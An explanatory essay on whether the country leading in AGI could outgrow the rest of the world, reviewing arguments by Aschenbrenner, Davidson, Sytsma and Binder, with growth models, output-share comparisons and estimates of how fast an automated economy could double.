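# Could the country that leads in AGI outgrow the rest of the world?

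## What does it mean for one country to outgrow the world?

A country outgrows the rest of the world when its economy grows so much faster than everyone else's, and for so long, that all the others combined are small beside it. The idea mostly interests people who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all, or nearly all, of the economically useful tasks that people can do. Some of them think that the first country to build AGI could grow at rates no large economy has ever sustained, and that its rivals would then become strategically irrelevant without a war. If they are right, that is a reason to race to build AGI first.

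The argument is that a lead in AGI could make a country's economy grow faster than others, which would raise its share of world output, and that a large enough share would give it power over everyone else. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of power a decisive strategic advantage, which an actor has when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Tom Davidson's essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), calls military dominance one obvious route to such an advantage and asks whether economic growth could be another. A country that outgrew its rivals would not have to attack anyone or break any international norm.

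### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

The most confident version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he considers it plausible that robotics and full automation would raise economic growth to tens of percent a year. He then predicts that within a decade at most "the GDP of those with the lead would trounce those behind". He gives no calculation for this prediction, which takes up part of one sentence in a chapter mostly about war. He is interested in output mainly as the capacity to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He also expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to bring a military lead large enough to disarm a nuclear power, but most of that argument is about new technology and doesn't depend on the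 leader's share of world output.

Aschenbrenner argues that once the American and Chinese governments both take AGI seriously, each will see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thinks a safety treaty between them is fanciful, and wants the United States and its allies to be far enough ahead that they can use part of their lead to work on safety. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), also quoted his warning that American laboratories, without better security, would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Such quick leaks would make it hard for the leader to outgrow other countries, so this warning is in tension with his prediction that a lead of months could become permanent.

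Researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, have modelled the decision to race as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of moving first and perceived risks such as uncontrolled AGI, misuse and great-power conflict. Their model suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until states design ways to coordinate. A prize as large as economic supremacy would make coordination harder, so it matters whether the prize is real, and it may also matter whether people believe it is. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner's story of a national-security contest is "performative", because telling it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. The same could be true of the forecast that one country will outgrow the world, since a government that expects its rival to outgrow it has a motive to race, steal or sabotage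 even if the expectation is wrong.

Davidson is much more guarded, labeling his post "speculative and tentative". He expects a gap to widen because growth after AGI may keep accelerating, so the larger economy would also grow faster. In the extreme case, the leader would end up producing more than 99% of world output. He concludes that the leading AI country, the United States or China, likely could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to block technological diffusion. Diffusion is the spread of technologies to countries that did not invent them, by sale, copying, spying or the movement of people. He leaves open whether any government would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a bloc, in which the United States and its allies extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

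Davidson does not recommend the project either. He expects that shutting other democracies out of trade would go against American values and leave everyone poorer, including Americans. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and he sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop a runaway leader.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma of RAND (2026) adapts Bostrom's term to economics. He defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a situation in which feedback among AI capability, deployment and investment keeps widening the leader's advantage, so that the follower becomes less and less able to contest it. Because the term describes how the gap is changing, a country may have a DEA while only slightly ahead, or be far ahead without one. Sytsma calls the outcome "a robust structural possibility but not an inevitability" and warns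 against reading his simulations as precise forecasts. He assumes that AGI substitutes perfectly for human labour and that countries can deploy it reliably.

In a newsletter post of the same title, Sytsma adds that his model traces income gaps between two blocs and leaves out military power, alliances and third countries. So the most formal version of the claim does not cover Bostrom's last step. Sytsma can use the model to study when a lead compounds, but a growth model cannot show what a nuclear-armed state with 1% of world output could still refuse to do.

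The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, considers a milder form of the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It asks whether AI could bring a second Great Divergence. The first came with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The Council sets AGI aside as beyond its scope and reviews estimates for AI that replaces only part of human work. The estimated gains in the level of GDP range from about 1% to 45%, mostly after ten years. For AI that can do every human task, the Council cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows by 45% *a year*. By comparison, a 45% gain over ten years adds less than four percentage points to growth each year. That would greatly improve a country's standing, but forecasts of one country dwarfing the rest within a decade or two depend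 on growth much closer to Hanson's figure.

### Output, shares and growth rates

People use the word AGI to mean at least two things. The Council's definition covers all the *intellectual* tasks that humans can perform. Davidson also has in mind the automation of physical labour, Aschenbrenner's growth forecast depends on robotics, and under Sytsma's perfect substitution no job needs a person. Software that can do only intellectual tasks still needs people to lay cables and run factories, so a country could have AGI in the Council's sense for some years before any of these growth forecasts applied.

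Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year, and a country's output share is its GDP divided by world GDP. GDP counts production in the country where it happens, regardless of who owns the technology. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in German factories how to build robots. Most of the value of those robots would count as German output, and only the fee for the AI's services would count as American. A country could therefore lead the world in AI while much of the resulting growth counted toward other countries' GDP.

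Countries' shares of world output change only when their growth rates differ. The growth differential is the leader's annual growth rate minus its rivals'. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 4% a year while the other grows at 2%, the faster one takes about 36 years to become twice as large as the slower. At 30% and 3%, it takes about three years. Growth of about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate, is called explosive growth.

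Some small economies have already grown much faster than the rest of the world. Guyana's economy grew by 63% in 2022 and 44% in 2024, after it began pumping offshore oil, according to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026). But Guyana still accounts for a tiny share of world output, and the IMF projects that its growth will slow to 1.1% in 2031. A country must start with a large economy, or sustain very fast growth for many years, before it noticeably reduces other countries' shares of world output.

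The growth rates of the largest economies differ by only a few percentage points today, and the United States is growing more slowly than the world as a whole. The IMF's October 2026 forecasts, reported in SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*, put this year's growth at 2.3% in the United States, 1.4% in the European Union, 4.5% in China and 3.1% worldwide. China is growing 2.2 percentage points faster than the United States, and the IMF's April projections have it growing 1.5 points faster in 2031. For the United States to outgrow the world, AGI would have to reverse this gap and then make it very large.

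### Two ways to compare economies

To compare national outputs, economists convert them to one currency using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP). Market exchange rates are the rates at which people trade currencies, while PPP rates equalise the price of a common basket of goods. A haircut costs less in Chengdu than in Chicago, so at market rates the Chinese haircut adds less to world output, even though the service is the same. PPP corrects for this, which makes poorer countries with low prices look larger.

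Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026* reports October 2025 IMF projections at market rates, which put world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion, including $31.8 trillion from the United States and $20.7 trillion from China. Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) uses the same IMF edition and puts China 11.7 trillion international dollars ahead of the United States at PPP. An international dollar buys what a US dollar buys in the United States, so US output is the same on both measures and China's is about 43.5 trillion at PPP. The IMF's April 2026 figure for world output at PPP is 222.8 trillion. Dividing each country's output by the world total gives the first two rows below.

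| Share of world output | Market exchange rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | 26% | 14% |
| China (2026) | 17% | 20% |
| European Union (2025) | higher than at PPP | 14% |
| Advanced economies, as a stand-in for the United States and its allies (2025) | about 60% | about 40% |

According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the European Union's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. The Council doesn't say how it converted currencies. It probably used purchasing power parity (PPP), because rich regions with high prices have a larger share of world GDP at market exchange rates than at PPP.

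The last row is an estimate from growth rates. In 2025 the advanced economies, which include the United States, the euro area, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia, grew by 1.9%, and emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4%. The IMF put world growth at 3.4% when weighting countries by their output at PPP, which implies that the advanced economies had about 40% of world output. With weights based on market exchange rates, it put world growth at 2.9%, which implies a share of about 60%. Rounding could shift either estimate by several points. The group also only approximates an alliance, since it includes Switzerland and Hong Kong but excludes Poland and Türkiye, which are NATO members.

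The United States has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates, but at purchasing power parity (PPP) China's is larger by more than a third. Davidson writes that the United States has about 25% of world GDP and that, together with its allies, it already has more than half. Both statements fit market rates, but at PPP the American share is nearer to 14% and the allied group probably falls short of half. Davidson thinks a country or bloc must start above half if the countries it leaves out can trade with one another, so whether a US-led bloc meets his condition today depends on the conversion rate. To reach half of world output alone, the United States would have to grow its economy nearly threefold relative to the rest of the world's at market rates, and sixfold at PPP.

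Which measure is better depends on the question. Market rates show what a country can buy from others, such as oil or chipmaking machines, while PPP comes closer to showing what it can make and whom it can hire at home. Market-rate shares can also change when production does not. If every other currency rose by 10% against the dollar, the American share would drop from about 26% to 24%. PPP therefore looks like the better guide for a forecast about productive capacity, but it relies on a basket of goods common to all countries. A leader with AGI might make many things that no other country makes, and statisticians would have no foreign prices to compare them with.

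### Total output and output per person

Davidson writes about total output and Sytsma about income per person, and a country can lead on one while trailing on the other. China's economy is larger than that of the US at purchasing power parity, but its GDP per person in 2022 was about $19,000, compared with about $52,000 in the US, according to a chart that Davidson reproduces.

The difference between total output and output per person matters when interpreting Sytsma's results. He uses the label DEA-100 for a simulated path on which the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. China has roughly four times as many people as the United States. If the United States led, a hundredfold gap per person would make its total output about 25 times China's, or about 96% of their combined output. If China led, the same gap would make its total output about 400 times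 that of the United States. Total output is the more natural measure of strategic weight because it limits how much a state can build, while output per person is a better guide to living standards. If machines come to do nearly all the work, population will no longer limit what a country can produce, and the two measures may diverge further.

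## Why would an early lead in output widen by itself?

A lead widens by itself only if being larger makes an economy grow faster. That isn't happening today. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates but is growing more slowly than the world as a whole. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that AGI would make larger economies grow faster. He calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument, because superexponential growth is growth whose rate rises over time.

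### From output to labour and back

At present a country cannot turn its output into more workers. It can buy more machines, but machines need people to run them, and the number of people depends on births and migration. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives the example of laptops. If a billion new laptops went to the workers who would benefit most, world output would rise. A second billion would help somewhat, but after ten billion the next billion would make little difference, because there would be too few people to use them.

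An AI system that can do anything a person could do with a laptop removes that limit, since a country can then buy the user along with the machine. If AGI can also do physical work, the argument goes like this:

1. A country invests part of its output in chips, robots and power plants, which add to its labour force.
2. The larger labour force produces more output, so the country can invest more the next year.
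3. Some of the new labour does research, and better technology raises what every machine and AI worker produces. Doubling the machines and AI workers therefore more than doubles output.
4. Because output rises faster than the stock of machines, each doubling takes less time than the last. A larger economy is further along this path, so it grows faster than a smaller one.

Davidson mainly emphasises turning output into labour, and mentions research only as one of the feedback loops that economies already have. But growth would accelerate only if technology kept improving, because a fully automated economy with fixed technology would grow quickly at a steady rate.

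Davidson thinks a similar loop drove growth for most of history. New ideas improved farming, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they got wealthier. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since 1900, which fits this account. AGI would restore the loop by adding AI systems instead of people. Davidson acknowledges that most papers on long-run growth instead attribute the rise in the growth rate to a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect AGI to raise it again. The early data are too poor to show which explanation is right, and growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to AD 1500.

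### Two economies under three laws of growth

American and Chinese outputs are about $30 trillion and $20 trillion a year at market exchange rates. If two closed economies of those sizes grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one stays 1.5 times the size of the smaller one, whether that rate is 3% or 300%. If the larger one grows at 3% and the smaller at 2%, the ratio rises by about 1% a year.

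Davidson's charts use hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate is proportional to output. An economy with output Y grows at the rate kY, where k is a constant. If its starting output is Y₀, its output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

With k = 0.001, the two economies start out growing at 3% and 2%. The table shows the larger economy's output as a multiple of the smaller one's.

| Year | Both grow at 3% | 3% and 2% | Hyperbolic growth |
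|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6 |
| 33 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 51 |

For the first twenty years, hyperbolic growth looks much like ordinary unequal growth. By year 30, the larger economy has grown tenfold, to 300, while the smaller has reached 50. Three years later, the larger is at 3,000 and the smaller at 59.

Both economies are moving along the same curve. The smaller one needs about 17 years to grow from 20 to 30, where the larger one began, and it stays 17 years behind from then on. Because the curve keeps getting steeper, the gap in output grows much larger over time.

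Under this equation, the larger economy outgrows the smaller one, regardless of which country is ahead in AI. The larger economy would be China if output is measured at purchasing power parity. A lead in AI could matter if it gave a country a higher k or an earlier start. In the example, the smaller economy would overtake the larger one if its k were above 0.0015, because its growth rate would then start above 3%.

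The equation must eventually stop working. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The larger economy doubles in about 17 years, then about 8, then about 4, and by year 33.3 it would have doubled infinitely many times. No real economy could do that, because building factories and running experiments take time, and land, energy and materials are finite. Some of these limits may be distant. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that people use only about 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth.

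A well-known hyperbolic forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and concluded it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), presumes they were joking. In his data, population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, about sixty years before the predicted date, and then slowed. He attributes the slowdown to rising incomes.

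How far the leader gets ahead depends on how fast growth becomes before the equation stops holding. Suppose both economies follow it until they reach a maximum growth rate, then continue at that rate. The ratio of their sizes stops changing once the smaller economy also reaches the maximum. The larger economy ends up about 5 times the size of the smaller if the maximum is 10% a year, compounded continuously, and almost 150 times the size if it is 30%. This fits Davidson's remark that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to account for the vast majority of world output.

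### Does a country grow on its own ideas?

The example assumes that each country's growth depends only on its own output and discoveries. Davidson makes this assumption openly, leaving out trade and the spread of technology at first and treating them later as objections. Historical evidence for the assumption comes from societies that really were cut off from one another.

In Kremer's model, every person has the same chance of inventing something, so a larger population improves its technology faster. Technology limits how many people the land can feed. These assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which gives Davidson's equation with people in place of output. Kremer found that world population grew roughly this way from prehistory until recent decades. Each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth a year.

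He then compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC the polar ice melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island, which is small. Kremer expected the larger regions, which presumably began with more people, to have made more progress by 1500. The table gives his figures for people per square kilometre in that year and the densities his model produces when he fits it to the Old World.

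| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated density in 1500 | Density in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, and the Americas came next, with agriculture and cities. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area had no effect, the four regions that still had people would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five regions one time in 120.

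That is striking, but it is only five cases. Kremer had no counts of the starting populations, so he assumed that every region began with the same density and used land area instead. Davidson, who cites the result as a match between technology and initial population, doesn't mention this in his summary. The model also puts the density of the Americas at about a sixth of the estimated figure. Kremer suggests that errors in the early population figures or differences in land quality may explain part of the gap, but he accepts that the model may be too simple.

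The effect of a small population is also hard to separate from the effect of isolation. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the Jared Diamond article that Kremer cites on Tasmania, attributes some of the differences in technological development to isolation itself. According to *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Pacific islands with small populations had simpler tools around the time of early European contact. Two earlier studies of continental peoples had found no link between population and tools. But according to the Oceania study, those studies had no data on contact between groups, which would matter if people can learn from their neighbours.

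Kremer's model no longer implies that the larger country grows faster if technology can travel between countries. He points this out himself, and it is the most important limit on applying his model to modern countries. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was rich because it could use technology invented elsewhere. He adds that over short periods, or when comparing countries, differences in institutions may affect research more than population does. His evidence from isolated regions therefore supports Davidson's premise for a country that its rivals cannot learn from, but it is weak evidence about the United States and China over a few decades.

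Kremer says the size effect disappears even if technology spreads with a very long delay. But the same delay leaves a country much further behind when growth is fast. A country that is otherwise identical to the leader but adopts everything ten years late will have about three-quarters of the leader's output if the leader grows at 3% a year, and about one-fourteenth if the leader grows at 30%. If growth keeps accelerating, a fixed delay leaves the country further and further behind in output, much as the 17-year gap did in the example.

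### When ideas get harder to find

The main theoretical objection is that each new idea may take more work to find than the last. If so, progress might stay at the same pace or slow down even as the number of AI researchers grows.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out when growth would accelerate anyway. In their model of an economy that AI has fully automated, output is Y = AKᵝ, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including those that run AI workers. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is investment in research. A higher φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a lower λ means that adding researchers helps less. Growth accelerates if

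λ/φ + β > 1

The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from a 2020 study of the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort has to rise about ninefold for every doubling of productivity to keep productivity growing at the same rate. The condition still holds with returns this poor, as long as β is above 0.68. For example, if β is 1 and a country doubles both its machines and its research effort, technology eventually improves by about 25%, so output rises to about two and a half times its previous level. The country can then double both again in less time.

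The condition also helps explain why growth isn't accelerating now. People still do much of the work, and Erdil and Besiroglu elsewhere give machines and other capital a weight, β, of only 0.3 in production. Adding 0.32 gives about 0.6, well short of the 1 needed for acceleration. AGI would raise β because machines could then replace the labour too. Growth would still not accelerate if scarce land or minerals, or tasks that only people can do, kept β below 0.68.

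But meeting this condition is not enough to justify Davidson's equation, which makes the growth rate proportional to output. If β is 1 and returns are 0.32, Erdil and Besiroglu's proof guarantees only that the growth rate rises with roughly the fourth root of output, even if doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. By the time the economy that starts at 30 has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times the size of its rival under Davidson's equation, but only about 3 times the size under the fourth-root law. The lead still widens by itself, but the leader has to grow enormously before the gap becomes overwhelming.

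Some researchers expect acceleration to begin in a narrower part of the economy, with a software intelligence explosion in which AI systems would improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more hardware. The condition for this is stricter, because software research alone doesn't benefit from a growing stock of machines. The returns to research must then exceed 1, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In one case from the paper, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth rate of software quality rises tenfold in about 17 months.

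*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains the threshold in terms of the supply of automated researchers. Progress speeds up if doubling research effort more than doubles that supply, and slows down if it less than doubles it. Tasks that improve slowly can also hold back the whole process, because they take up a growing share of the cost of research.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. The figure is about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are rough judgements about AI progress, so they don't show that a whole economy would accelerate. The source of the acceleration matters to a national lead because a rival can steal software more easily than a chip factory.

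Several weak feedback loops can also combine to accelerate growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere are enough to keep growth accelerating. In the model, bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

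### Fast growth with fixed technology

AGI could make growth much faster without making a lead widen. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a country where AI can do all the work but technology never improves. The country invests in AI workers and other machines. Doubling both doubles output, which doubles investment, so the economy keeps growing at the same rate however large it gets. That rate could be more than 30% a year, depending on how much of its output the country saves and how much an AI worker costs.

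Two such economies with the same saving rate and the same costs would keep the same ratio of output forever. A country that automated earlier would grow faster than its rival, but only until the rival had automated too.

Economic models produce fast growth more readily than accelerating growth. In their review of these models, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own. A forecast of very fast growth therefore does not imply that the leader will pull away.

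With fixed technology, a lasting difference in growth rates would have to come from something other than the size of the economy, such as the saving rate. If depreciation is small, a country that saves 30% of its output grows 1.5 times as fast as one that saves 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu note that East Asian countries, including China, have had much higher saving rates than Western ones. If that difference continued, China could outgrow the United States in this model even if the United States automated first.

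## How fast could an economy with AGI grow?

Researchers who assume that machines can do all the work mostly estimate that the economy would grow by 30% to 100% a year. Researchers who think some essential work will still need people expect much less. Most of the gap comes from how far they expect automation to go. Almost all of their models describe either the whole world or a single economy with no rivals, so they can't show how much faster the leading country would grow than the rest.

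### When machines replace workers

The economist Robin Hanson published an early estimate in 2001. In his model, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, intelligent machines start out expensive and do only the jobs where they have the biggest advantage over people. As computers get cheaper, machines take over most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves. Erdil and Besiroglu give that rate as 40% a year, while the Council of Economic Advisers gives Hanson's figure as 45%. At either rate, the economy doubles about every two years. Growth would be slower if hardware progress slowed. The model doesn't include rival countries, so anyone using it to estimate a leader's advantage would have to add how long its rivals took to automate.

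Davidson's 2021 report set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. At that rate, world output would double every two or three years instead of every 20 to 30. Electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years, and Davidson points out that it would take seven at ten times the speed. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold but count only growth above world output's previous peak, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't qualify.

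A forecast of world growth doesn't show which countries would grow fastest. If every country grew at 30%, each country's share of world output would stay the same. But if only the United States, which produces 26% of world output at market exchange rates, sped up while every other country kept growing at 3%, the US economy would have to grow by about 107% in a year to bring world growth to 30%. If the US economy grew at 30%, world output would grow by only about 10%. One country could therefore pull away quickly even if world growth never reached 30%.

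Erdil and Besiroglu also work out how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to pass 30% a year with fixed technology. Using American figures for capital and labour, they find that a country that invests a fraction s of its output passes the threshold if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost of an AI system that does the work of one person. They take the human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices they use, an AI worker then costs about $15,000, and a country that invests 20% of its output just reaches the threshold. Western countries have historically saved about that much.

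The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If depreciation is small, growth in this model is proportional to s divided by c^0.7. An AI worker that cost $150,000 would therefore cut growth from 30% to about 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in building up the AI workforce reduce growth only slightly.

Erdil and Besiroglu are arguing about world output, but their calculation describes one country with American proportions of labour and capital. To apply it to a real country, one would also have to account for the supply of chips, because a country that imports them can't expand its AI workforce faster than foreign factories are able and willing to supply them.

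If machines took over many tasks within a few years, output would jump, even if growth then fell back. The jump would raise the leader's share of world output, but rivals that automated later would get the same jump.

### How fast can factories copy themselves?

In these models, a country can add machines by spending money. But people also have to dig the ore, make the steel and build the factories. If machines did that work too, growth would depend on how long a set of mines, factories and robots took to produce a second set.

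In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this kind of growth to start after AI has taken over intellectual work, and to be slower than progress in AI. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even if it had a perfect design.

Before the robots exist, AI could direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine people wearing phones with cameras and microphones while AI advises each of them and reorganises factories. They guess that individual workers would produce twice as much, that better management would triple firms' output, and that office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. They put the combined gain at about tenfold, which would be growth of 26% a year if spread over ten years. But a country could make this gain only once, and the guesses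 are generous, since the average firm would have to become about as productive as today's best.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of fully automated production by comparing what factories make with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of their physical capital. If they had reinvested all of it, their capital would have doubled in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

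They check the figure by calculating how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of manual work a year would pay for itself in five months. However, a fast-growing robot industry would need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so they lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and planners whose pay is part of a robot's price today.

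These numbers are rough, and the paper isn't consistent about them. The first doubling takes on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix. Either would be fast, given that the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when they were in high demand. Doubling the number of robots would at first fall far short of doubling GDP, because there are still so few robots.

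Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed estimate. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. A machine maker needs steel and electronics, a steel mill needs ore, coal and electricity, and so on through 398 sectors. Binder adds how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. If nobody consumes anything, the economy has to satisfy

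x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every sector's output. Ax is what industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. Binder solves for the g at which all sectors can grow together, known as the von Neumann growth rate. With free labour and factories running around the clock, the economy would double every ten months.

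Binder finds that the cost of robots and data centres makes little difference to growth. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. For computing, he uses the same estimate of the human brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu, and he notes that its plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. An error in that estimate would affect his results less than theirs. If robots cost ten times as much and AI workers needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Most investment would go into buildings, machinery and metals in any case.

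No country has an economy like this yet. Machinery would make up about 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today, and construction about 20%, compared with 5%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly the US economy could make this transition without consumption falling below its current level. He uses energy production as a proxy for the economy's size, since everything else needs energy. If the country invests half its output and construction takes half a year, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If it invests 30% and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

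An economy that could eventually double every year or so would grow by only about 17% a year over the first four years. Binder also starts counting when robots can already do every job, so those four years don't include the years companies would spend perfecting the robots and building the first robot factories.

On the other hand, producers might change their methods once labour was cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that this could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Firms would no longer need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. They could buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, or go back to older methods that used more workers and fewer machines. He calls these changes a grab bag and is surest about the savings on things only human staff need, such as offices.

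By Binder's measure, American industry could have copied itself more than twice as fast in 1947 as now, because firms have since replaced workers with expensive machinery. In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he says he expects China's rate to be somewhat higher than America's for a similar reason, but that he could not find reliable Chinese data. If he is right, the United States would need an earlier start or a higher investment rate to outgrow China in this way.

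### Growth that speeds up

Binder's figures leave out new technology. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, so that growth speeds up. Using experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it people have made, they find that production across the whole economy has to double about three times before costs halve. Robots that cost half as much to make would multiply twice as fast. If each of the first three doublings takes a year, the next three take 18 months altogether, the three after that take nine months, and the total stays under six years however many doublings follow.

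This is hyperbolic growth again, and it would have to stop somewhere. Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for machines, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also extend the experience curves up to the number of robots that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. Their conservative version gives a doubling time of a few days, and their most aggressive version gives less than a second. Extrapolations this long deserve little weight, and Davidson and Hadshar caution that a single type of equipment whose costs fell more slowly could hold back all the rest.

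Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If growth accelerated, the same head start would mean a larger and larger multiple.

Binder models a closed economy that uses American production methods, so the model is easier to apply to one country than a forecast of world output is. But a real country would need to have every industry in the tables or import the products of any it lacked.

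### What could slow it down?

Binder also estimates how much various limits would slow growth. The table shows his results converted to annual growth, with the doubling time in brackets. Each row also includes the limits from the rows above it.

| Limit added | Factories run as they do now | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 84% (1.1 years) | 134% (0.8 years) |
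| Cost of robots and computing | 75% (1.2 years) | 120% (0.9 years) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 67% (1.4 years) | 101% (1.0 years) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 57% (1.5 years) | 80% (1.2 years) |
| Consumption | 26% (3.0 years) | 38% (2.2 years) |

**Consumption.** People want to consume part of what they produce, which slows growth at least as much as all the other limits combined. If factories also ran as they do now, growth would fall just short of the 30% threshold. Binder chose the consumption figures as an illustration, using a standard model in which a planner weighs present consumption against future growth.

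He suspects that real countries would invest more than that because they compete with one another. In his example, two economies of equal size could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does and the other reinvests only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. Erdil and Besiroglu are less sure whether saving would rise or fall. AI might concentrate wealth among people who save a lot, but people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now.

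A government that can hold down consumption might therefore have an advantage. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI.

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy would double every 0.9 years on fossil fuels, every 1.4 years on nuclear power, and every 1.5 years on solar power and batteries. These doubling times don't account for delays or consumption.

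The table allows for only part of this slowdown, since the row for mining and energy still has the economy doubling every year. The solar estimate also assumes four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is far too little for a reliable supply. But he expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need only two or three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, which would hardly slow growth.

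**Land.** Erdil and Besiroglu list land among the inputs that nobody can quickly produce more of. They fairly complain that people who cite such limits rarely say how fast growth could be before the limits took effect. But this omission doesn't show that the limits are distant.

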